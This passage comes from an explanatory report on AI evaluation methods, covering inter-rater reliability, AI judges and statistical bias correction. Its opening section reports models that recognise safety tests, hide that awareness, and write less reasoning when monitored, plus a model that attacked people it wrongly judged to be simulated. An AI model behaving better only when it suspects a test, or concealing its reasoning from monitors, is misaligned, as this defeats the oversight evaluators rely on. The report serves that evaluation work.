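One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. If the institute built a fictional company to test for deception, for example, its emails shouldn't all have timestamps from the same minute. But more capable models may notice subtler flaws, so a test that is realistic enough for one version may not be for the next.

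Evaluators can also study real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The institute could measure sycophancy in a sample of conversations, with users' permission, and check whether the difference between versions matches the one in its test. This works well for common behaviours but reveals little about rare ones, such as helping with a weapon, and the results usually come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

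A third option is to report results separately for runs in which the model did and did not express suspicion. The two groups may not be directly comparable, because the most blatant prompts are likely to arouse the most suspicion and may also differ in how much bad behaviour they provoke. A bigger problem is that the model may suspect a test without saying so. Suppose a model deceives users in 9% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. In 1,000 runs, it expresses suspicion in 400, suspects a test silently in 300 and suspects nothing in 300. The overall deception rate is 3.4%. Excluding the runs with expressed suspicion raises the rate to 5%, which is still well below the 9% rate when the model suspects nothing.

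Models may often recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because a model may be able to recognize a test without using that knowledge in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they were told they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

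Harmful behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

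Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to deal with awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words. Evaluators could then suppress the internal signs of this awareness, rerun the test and measure how the behaviour changes, although the intervention might also alter other behaviour. Developers' reluctance to share weights is an obstacle, but a secure enclave could in principle let outsiders run these experiments without taking a copy of the model.

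## Measuring agreement between raters

Scores for a model's responses are of little use if they depend on who gives them. *Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which independent raters agree, while *intra-rater reliability*, or self-consistency, is the extent to which one rater gives an item the same score on different occasions. *Accuracy* is how often the scores are right. Two raters who mark every response "not sycophantic" agree perfectly with each other and with themselves, but they miss every sycophantic response.

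### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement, written Pₒ, is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but two raters who answered by tossing coins would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products gives Pₑ. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

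Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance:

Dₒ = (1/n) × Σ o(c,k) × δ²(c,k)

Dₑ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c,k)

Both sums run over every pair of possible scores c and k. The other symbols are:

- n is the number of scores that have at least one other score for the same item to compare with.
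- n(c) and n(k) are the numbers of times the raters gave the scores c and k.
- o(c,k) counts how often c and k occur together on the same item. If an item has m scores, each pair counts 1/(m − 1), so that every score carries the same weight.
- δ²(c,k) is the squared distance between the two scores. For unordered categories it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers on an even scale it is (c − k)².

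For two raters and a yes-or-no question, this reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n(yes) × n(no))

where d is the number of items on which the raters disagree.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories, no missing scores | Cohen's kappa or alpha |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or alpha |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or alpha |
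| Three or more raters and an ordered scale, or missing scores | Alpha |

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure because it covers all of these cases. Researchers who use alpha must still choose how to define the distance between scores. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers score 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 possible scores blank. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as names of categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A registered plan should therefore specify the distance as well as the measure.

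On an ordered scale, an unweighted measure can understate how well raters agree. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people rate the correctness of 43 answers from a university chatbot on a scale from 0 to 2. Alpha, which treated the scores as ordered, was 0.69, while Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. The raters often split between 1 and 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as complete disagreement.

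Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of scores, while alpha pools all the raters' scores. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics, recommend pooled measures for judging whether a scoring procedure would work with other raters. The choice seldom matters much, and they had to experiment a lot to construct an example in which kappa (0.801) and a pooled measure (0.7995) fell on opposite sides of 0.80.

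### The same 90% agreement with different kappas

Suppose two of the institute's raters look for flattery, which is common, in 100 transcripts where users ask for feedback on their own writing. They then look for deception, which is rare, in another 100 transcripts.

| | Flattery | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Only rater A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says yes | 5 | 5 |
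| Both raters say no | 45 | 88 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

For flattery, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For deception, each rater says yes to 7 transcripts in 100, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.870, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23. The simplified formula for alpha gives 1 − 199 × 10 / (100 × 100) = 0.80 for flattery and 1 − 199 × 10 / (14 × 186) = 0.24 for deception.

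A rater who marked every transcript "no deception" without reading it would agree with rater A on 93 of the 100 transcripts, more often than rater B does. Artstein and Poesio argue that the low kappa is justified in such cases. When one category is very common, careless scoring also produces high agreement, so reliability depends on whether raters agree on the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that for rare categories, kappa is close to the share of one rater's positive cases that the other confirms. Here, rater B confirms only 2 of the 7 transcripts that rater A marks as deceptive, or 29%.

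Other researchers regard such low values as a flaw in the measure. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, mention a proposal to use another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, when categories are unbalanced. AC1 would be 0.80 for flattery and 0.89 for deception. A safety evaluator needs deception to score lower than flattery here, because these raters can't agree on which transcripts contain the deception.

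Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is, as well as on the raters. Suppose each rater classifies 95% of transcripts correctly, whether or not they contain deception, and the raters' errors are independent. If half of the transcripts contain deception, kappa will be about 0.81. If 5% do, it will be about 0.45, even though the raters are just as accurate. The lower kappa still reflects a real problem, because half of each rater's "yes" marks would be wrong in the 5% case.

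For rare behaviours, evaluators should therefore publish all four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures. They should also state how often each rater said yes and how often the raters confirmed each other's positive cases. To help evaluators choose a large enough sample, ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives a rule of thumb that each category should produce at least five agreements by chance. Flattery would need 20 transcripts to meet this rule, but deception, at 7%, would need about 1,000. The institute could save work by adding transcripts an AI judge has flagged as suspicious, but the resulting kappa would describe that enriched sample, not ordinary use.

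### Where the thresholds come from

Many researchers treat 0.80 as good reliability and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.80 threshold to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. That observation came from practical experience in one field and concerned one use of the data. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff's original proposal of 0.67 was "highly tentative and cautious", and he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Both thresholds became customary in computational linguistics after Carletta's influential 1996 paper.

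Using 0.80 as the kappa threshold also assumes that disagreements are random. Reidsma and Carletta simulated coders with different faults, trained a small neural network on their labels and compared its measured accuracy with its true accuracy. The measured accuracy was too low when coders made random mistakes, but it could be too high when they overused one label, in one setting even with a kappa above 0.80.

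The other common scale, from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch describe the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and introduced the labels to keep their vocabulary consistent while discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

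A kappa of 0.75 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the scores are used. A kappa of 0.75 might be enough to rank ten models by average politeness but far too low to decide which individual transcripts show an attempted cyberattack.

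A point estimate above a threshold also means little without its confidence interval. For flattery, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from 0.68 to 0.92, so the raters' true kappa could easily be below 0.70. For deception, it runs from −0.09 to 0.56, which includes zero, meaning no agreement beyond chance. If yes and no answers were evenly split, it would take about 430 transcripts for the interval around a kappa of 0.85 to have a lower end of 0.80. Showing that agreement is significantly better than chance isn't enough. Artstein and Poesio note that Jacob Cohen, who invented kappa, called that trivial because a useful measurement has to do much better.

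### AI judges that disagree with themselves

An AI judge can score the same response twice without remembering the first attempt, so its self-consistency is easy to measure. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. Alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3 when the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. Alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively, when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

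Stronger models may have much less of this problem. In April 2026, Marston and colleagues ran 46 model configurations seven times each on the simpler task of naming the main need a refugee expresses in an interview. The models that matched human coders well gave each transcript the same code in all seven runs, while Mistral Large 3 changed its answer on a third of the transcripts.

Evaluators can make a judge's output almost constant by turning off the randomness in its word choices, but the judge then repeats its errors as consistently as its correct answers. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores when randomness was off, and 0.67 when the scores from five random runs were averaged. An average can place a response between a 4 and a 5, which a single whole-number score can't.

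The same experiment shows that self-consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the scoring criteria and the model answer from GPT-4o's instructions, its alpha across runs barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but its correlation with human scores fell from 0.67 to 0.49.

### Agreement that varies by criterion

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges to score chatbot responses on six criteria, including safety, helpfulness and whether the response gave warnings. Of these responses, 300 were to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 were to requests involving violence and other overt harms. The judges then scored translations of the same responses into five languages. Their verdicts should have stayed the same, since the meaning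 had not changed.

When the criterion was whether a response was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha across languages of 0.80 for overt harms and 0.46 for advice, and Llama 3.3 had alphas of 0.79 and 0.51. Alpha was not higher for overt harms on every criterion. When the criterion was whether the response explained its decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an alpha of 0.97 for advice and 0.20 for overt harms.

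The study also contains real cases that resemble the invented deception table. The Command-A model gave matching verdicts 99.9% of the time when judging whether a response to an advice request was a refusal, but its alpha was 0.00 because it hardly ever recorded a refusal. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the responses, gave them all the same safety verdict, so its alpha was undefined because the formula then divides zero by zero. Neither result shows that the judge could recognise the rare case if it occurred.

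In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots answer users who show signs of psychosis. They turned published case descriptions into 16 user messages and collected answers from four models. Two people independently judged the 64 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa over these 448 judgments was 0.80, which the paper calls "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another. The raters then settled their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers compared three AI judges with the resulting consensus.

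Of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 (Kimi) to 1.00 (Gemini, on whether the answer failed to recommend professional help). A majority vote of the judges reached 0.74 overall but only 0.34 on whether an answer embellished the user's delusion. An evaluator who read only the overall figure might rely on the judges for the criterion where they were weakest. The figures for individual criteria are imprecise because each is based on 64 answers.

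Gemini probably trailed the human raters by more than the difference between its score of 0.75 and theirs of 0.80. The raters' score measures agreement between two people who both make mistakes, whereas Gemini was compared with a consensus from which discussion should have removed many of those mistakes. If discussion favoured each rater about equally often, an average rater would have a kappa of about 0.90 with the consensus, although this figure is inflated because the raters' own scores went into the consensus. The raters also had no clinical training, so high agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with psychiatrists would be.

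Marston and colleagues tested 46 configurations by having models code 150 synthetic interviews into nine categories. They compared each model's most frequent answer with codes from two experienced people, whose alpha with each other was 0.94. Using Krippendorff's cut-offs, they classed 32 configurations as reliable (alpha of at least 0.80), six as tentative and eight as unreliable. Alphas in the reliable group ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

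The boundaries between the groups are less certain than the counts make them look. With 150 interviews, an alpha near 0.80 could be off by about 0.07 in either direction, so models just above and just below that threshold may be equally good. The sorting is also inconsistent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning (0.651) is listed as tentative and a Gemma model (0.664) as unreliable, although both are below 0.67. The effect of reasoning is clearer, since turning it on raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha from 0.651 to 0.84.

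### Running a reliability requirement

A *reliability gate* is a level of agreement that raters must reach before their scores count. The institute could run one for sycophancy as follows:

1. It writes a rubric with examples. Two raters practise on 50 responses and discuss every disagreement.
2. In a pilot round, the raters score 50 more responses without discussion. The institute revises the rubric where they diverge, then freezes it.
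3. The raters independently score 200 new responses. To pass the gate, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for kappa must be at least 0.67. If they mark about 20% of responses as sycophantic, this takes an observed kappa of about 0.78.
4. If they pass, both raters independently score all 400 blinded responses in the main study. A third person, who doesn't know the versions either, settles the disagreements.
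5. If they fail, the institute may revise the rubric once and test the raters on 200 fresh responses. After a second failure, it reports that it could not measure sycophancy reliably and draws no conclusion about the versions.

The institute registers these rules, including the rule for what happens when agreement is too low, before anybody scores a response. Without that rule, a team that has already paid for the scoring will be tempted to lower the required level of agreement. One simple and honest option is to leave the measure out of the confirmatory tests, as Khan and colleagues did with directiveness.

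The published kappa should come from the scores before adjudication. Once raters have talked, their agreement no longer shows whether other people could reproduce the scores from the rubric. Krippendorff's stricter advice, as Artstein and Poesio summarise it, is to use at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently of one another and follow instructions fixed in advance. Artstein and Poesio add that long-standing colleagues may agree because they know what the project is looking for, rather than because they are following the instructions.

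Each method of resolving disagreements between raters has its own weakness. In the psychosis study, the two raters talked until they agreed, which lets the more confident one prevail. Marston and colleagues had a lead researcher read both coders' reasons and decide, which avoids that problem but makes one person's reading final. Either way, the final scores have no reliability figure of their own unless a second adjudicator repeats some of the decisions.

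The institute can require its AI judge to pass a similar check by comparing the judge's scores with the adjudicated human scores, separately for each behaviour. It should also check each version separately, because a judge might agree well with the human raters on helper-4.1 and poorly on helper-4.2.

### How a team can pass the gate without better scoring

Repeated attempts inflate measured agreement just as repeated tests inflate significance. Suppose the raters agree on 85% of responses and say yes about half the time, which gives a true kappa of 0.70. To pass the gate, they need an observed kappa of 0.80 on 100 responses, and they have a 10% chance of reaching it by luck. If the institute rewrites the rubric after each failure and the changes make no difference, the chance of passing within five rounds is 41%. After passing, the institute would report only the last round, with a kappa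 of at least 0.80.

Reusing the same responses is worse, because the raters remember what they agreed in discussion. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite SummEval, a collection of rated summaries in which the experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Such a rise can mean that raters understand the criteria better, or only that they have moved towards each other's scores. Testing them on new items would show which. In the psychosis study, the researchers took some care to avoid reuse by refining their criteria on three practice messages that were not among the 16 in the main study.

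A team can also raise kappa by removing hard items. If two raters both say yes to 40 responses, both say no to 40 and disagree on 20, ten in each direction, kappa is 0.60. Suppose the institute decides that 12 of the disputed responses, six from each direction, are "too ambiguous to score" and drops them. The raters now disagree on 8 of the remaining 88, and kappa is 0.82. The raters' judgment hasn't improved, and the result now applies only to the easier responses. If a new version of the model replaced crude compliments with subtler flattery, dropping the ambiguous responses would make it look better than it is.

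Narrowing the rubric has a similar effect. Raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a response contains the words "great question", but a model can flatter users without using them. Someone who knows which behaviour matters should therefore check that a revised rubric still describes it. The institute should report how many rounds it ran, the kappa in each, and how many items it dropped and why.

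### When disagreement is not error

Some raters disagree because they apply different standards. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the financial and similar advice as unsafe because it applied the rule that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields at all. The other judges did not apply that rule. More training on the rubric could make the judges agree, but only by deciding a policy question, and readers could not tell from the kappa who had decided it.

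Kappa doesn't show whether raters disagree because they apply different standards or because they make careless mistakes. In the flattery table, the raters disagree five times in each direction, which is what occasional slips by both would produce. If rater A had instead said yes in all ten disputed cases, kappa would still be 0.80. But all ten disagreements would go the same way by chance only about once in 500 tries, so rater A would almost certainly have a lower bar for flattery. Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, not just to accept or reject a scoring scheme, because an overall coefficient can hide differences between raters and between easy and hard items.

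The next step depends on why the raters disagree. If rater A has overlooked part of the rubric, the institute should retrain them. If the rubric doesn't specify whether praise for good work counts as flattery, the institute has to decide what it wants to measure. It could split the question in two, asking whether the response praises the user and whether the work deserves it. Raters will probably agree more on the praise than on the merit, and readers can then see which question depends more on the raters' judgment.

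If reasonable people would still disagree, forcing a consensus discards information. The institute could instead analyse each rater's scores separately. Suppose a strict rater finds sycophancy in 25% of the old version's responses and 21% of the new one's, and a lenient rater finds it in 15% and 11%. They disagree about how common sycophancy is, but both raters' scores fall by four percentage points. If only one rater's scores fell, the institute would have to report that the improvement depends on what counts as flattery. Comparing raters can't reveal a bias that they all share, such as a preference for longer answers.

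## Why high agreement does not make a finding true

Raters who share a bias can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Their scores are then reliable but lack *validity*, which is how well scores measure what the researchers want to measure. Two AI judges can easily share a bias, because they may have learned it from similar training data.

A bias that affects both versions equally does limited damage to a comparison. Let θ be the true rate of a behaviour, s the share of real cases that the judge catches and f the share of clean responses that it wrongly flags. On average the judge reports

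observed rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Suppose the judge catches 90% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, whichever version wrote them. True rates of 20% and 16% then appear as 22.0% and 18.6%. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.4, so the institute is more likely to miss it. If the true rates were equal, the observed rates would be equal too.

### An error that differs between versions

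Now suppose that both versions are sycophantic in 20% of responses, but the new one writes longer answers, and the judge tends to mistake padding for flattery. The judge still catches 90% of sycophantic responses in both versions, but it wrongly flags 5% of the old version's clean responses and 12% of the new version's.

| Share of all responses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sycophantic | 20.0% | 20.0% |
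| Correctly flagged | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Wrongly flagged | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Rate the judge reports | 22.0% | 27.6% |

With 1,000 responses per version, the false difference of 5.6 points has a p-value of about 0.004, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five behaviours. The judge's kappa with the truth, pooled across both versions, is about 0.75. Hiding the version names would not remove the false difference, because the judge is reacting to length.

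The kappa of 0.75 doesn't show whether the judge's errors create a false difference between the versions. A judge that wrongly flagged 8.5% of clean responses from each version would have the same kappa and produce no false difference. The two judges have the same total hits, misses and false alarms, so any measure calculated from those totals is the same for both.

Calculating kappa separately for each version helps a little. Kappa is 0.82 for the old version and 0.68 for the new one, but with only 100 human-scored responses per version, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if the kappas were equal, the judge could still bias the comparison by wrongly flagging clean responses from one version and missing real flattery in the other.

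A finding can be false even when kappa is much higher. If the judge made no mistakes on the old version and wrongly flagged 8% of the new version's clean responses, its overall kappa would be 0.91. The measured rates would be 20% and 26.4%, a larger false difference than before.

Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, because it reduces random error but not bias. The institute would declare a difference in about 15% of studies with 100 responses per version, about 30% with 250, about 83% with 1,000, and almost all with 4,000.

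### Why the risk can peak at "almost perfect" agreement

Arawjo simulated AI judges with different amounts of bias and random error, then counted how often ordinary tests on their scores falsely showed a difference between equally good groups. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement with humans was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range Landis and Koch label "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This held for several agreement measures, including a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by their squared distance. For continuous scores, the risk of a false positive kept rising as the correlation with human scores rose.

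Random error lowers agreement, but it also makes a biased judge less likely to produce a false finding. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses from each of two equally good versions on a continuous scale, and gives one version an undeserved bonus of 0.3 standard deviations. If random error reduces the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality to 0.32, the difference between versions will be statistically significant about 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.70, this rises to 32%. If the bonus is the judge's only error, the correlation is 0.99 and the difference is significant 56% of the time.

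Yes-or-no scores differ because a judge can't shift every answer slightly. It can only err by getting an answer completely wrong, and each such error lowers kappa. In Arawjo's simulations, a higher kappa did reduce the risk of false positives for these scores, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

These simulations undermine the common practice of reporting a high kappa and then running standard tests on the judge's scores. They are no reason to prefer a judge that agrees less with people, because they varied random error separately from bias, and in practice a better judge may have less of both.

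### A false finding from a carefully checked judge

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays that American students learning English wrote on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their average scores for the topics differed by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.47). Six AI models from six providers then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores.

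Arawjo imagined a researcher who had human scores for only 30 random essays per topic. The researcher would find a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement, and might then analyse only the AI scores. That analysis gives a p-value of 0.00019 for a difference among the topics, and three of the six topic pairs differ significantly after Holm's correction. The AI judges had mainly overrated essays about being busy, by 0.15 points, and slightly underrated those about distance learning.

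Averaging six judges did not remove the error because the judges partly shared it. Arawjo had also sampled at random and kept the human raters blind to the topic. Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such a finding can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

A biased judge can also hide an improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated data, a new prompt made a system's writing plainer and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge had an agreement of 0.83 with human scores, but it gave longer answers higher scores, and the plainer answers were shorter, so its scores changed by −0.08 points.

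### Correcting the judge with a sample of human scores

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human scores to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. The judge scores all N responses from a version, and people also score a random m of them. The estimate is then

corrected rate = judge's mean over all N + mean of (human − judge) over the m

Suppose people score a random 200 of each version's 1,000 responses. On average, the sycophancy rate they find will be 2.0 points below the judge's for the old version and 7.6 points below it for the new one. The corrected rates are 22.0 − 2.0 = 20% and 27.6 − 7.6 = 20%, so the false difference disappears. The institute can make this correction without knowing that length caused the difference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the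 model that makes the predictions.

The institute has to estimate the gap separately for each version. If it pooled the labelled responses, it would subtract the same 4.8 points from both rates and keep the whole false difference.

The correction costs precision, because the gap is itself an estimate from only 200 responses. The variance of a corrected rate is

V(human)/N + V(gap) × (1/m − 1/N)

V(human) is the variance of the human scores, here 0.16. V(gap) is the variance of the gap, which is the human score minus the judge's score on each response. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no scores, V(gap) equals the share of responses on which the human and the judge disagree, minus the square of the average gap. V(gap) is 0.060 for the old version and 0.110 for the new one.

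| Scores used for each version | Average difference | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 1,000 responses | 5.6 points | 1.8 to 9.4 |
| Humans only, 200 responses | 0 | −7.8 to 7.8 |
| Judge on 1,000, corrected with 200 human scores | 0 | −6.2 to 6.2 |
| Humans only, 1,000 responses | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 |

The corrected interval is as narrow as one from about 320 human scores per version, so using the judge has saved 120 human scores per version. But the institute's power to detect a fall from 20% to 15.2% is now only about a third, compared with about 80% when all 1,000 responses had accurate scores. More judge scores would hardly help. Even with a million per version, the interval would still extend 5.7 points either way, because only more human scores can make the estimate of the gap more precise.

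A poor judge can make the original method less precise than human scores alone. This happens when V(gap) exceeds V(human), which is a particular risk for rare behaviours. If 2% of responses were deceptive, and the judge caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the corrected interval would be about 50% wider than one from the human scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving an inaccurate judge less weight. Its guarantee applies to large samples, though, and Arawjo notes that with 15 to 50 human scores, the weight is uncertain and the method can still do worse than human scores alone.

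The sample that people check also has to be random. If they checked only responses that the judge had flagged, they would see its false alarms but none of its misses. Using the formula above on that sample would give the new version a sycophancy rate of about −7%. In Arawjo's simulations, non-random labelling raised the false-positive rate of a corrected t-test to as much as 21%. Evaluators can check more of the flagged responses if they know each response's chance of selection and use a method that accounts for it.

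Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and solve for the true rate. For the new version, this gives (0.276 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a bias-corrected estimator that can tolerate differences between the labelled responses and the rest, provided an assumption about the judge holds. The error rates must still be estimated separately for each version. If the institute applied the old version's 5% false-alarm rate to the new version, it would estimate 26.6% and make the false difference larger.

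### How good the judge must be, and how many labels it takes

Arawjo's rules of thumb use ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. With a method like PPI++, m human scores are worth about

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human scores. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which for yes-or-no scores corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. With 30 human scores among 300 responses, a ρ² of 0.4 makes the 30 worth about 47. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the judge adds so little that researchers should improve it or use the human scores alone. These thresholds indicate whether a judge is worth correcting. Arawjo considers the correction mandatory however high the agreement is.

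Researchers should collect at least 30 human scores per condition, and Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. The minimum of 15 is a practical cut-off, based loosely on simulations and on another team's finding that the method works poorly with very few labels. The judge would have a 16% chance of getting all 15 responses from the institute's new version right. The estimated bias would then be zero, and the calculation would treat the judge as perfect. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses per condition, with one judge error in each direction, and disclosing them.

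Researchers must also tune the judge on different responses from the ones they use to correct it. If they adjust its instructions until it matches the 30 human scores, the measured gap will be too small.

In the essay example, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random choices of the 30 essays per topic. The corrected analysis produced a finding in 3.7% of the repeats, while the uncorrected analysis, which never uses the human scores, produced one in all of them.

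### How often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. With the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong, and the errors fit the pattern of systematic error. With labels from GPT-4o, 26% of hypotheses with no effect came out significant, compared with about 8% when the labels were random, because random labels rarely favour one group. Depending on the model, 4% to 16% of real effects came out significant in the wrong direction.

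On one task, a model with 93% accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This evidence is limited because they had removed disputed items from most tasks. Only five tasks had agreement below 1, so there was little variation in agreement to compare with risk.

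They tested 21 remedies, which differed in how they chose items for human labelling, how they combined human and AI labels, and how they picked the model:

- Replacing some AI labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, left false positives at 30% or more.
- Discarding the AI labels and using 100 human ones reduced false positives to about 10%.
- Statistical corrections similar to prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, in one case to about 5%, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.
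- Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the overall error rate by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

With 1,000 human labels and no AI, about 20% of conclusions were still wrong. Part of that figure reflects the scoring, which counted a conclusion as wrong if its p-value fell on the other side of 0.05 from the p-value obtained with the full set of human labels. A smaller sample could therefore fail just because it had too little statistical power.

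Baumann and colleagues recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible. They found that human labels alone usually beat corrected combinations of human and model labels, whereas the combination did better in Arawjo's simulations. The disagreement may come from the quality of the judges, since Baumann and colleagues included many small models, and Arawjo's method also gains little from a poor judge. GPT-4o was among the best models Baumann and colleagues tested, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Evaluators can measure ρ² on their own task to find out which advice applies.

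### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask a different question in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*: does a model represent a group of human raters as well as one of its own members does? Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, compare how well the model and that rater each match the remaining raters.
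2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the higher cost of human work. The margin in their experiments was 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
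4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for the number of tests with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any dependence between them.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

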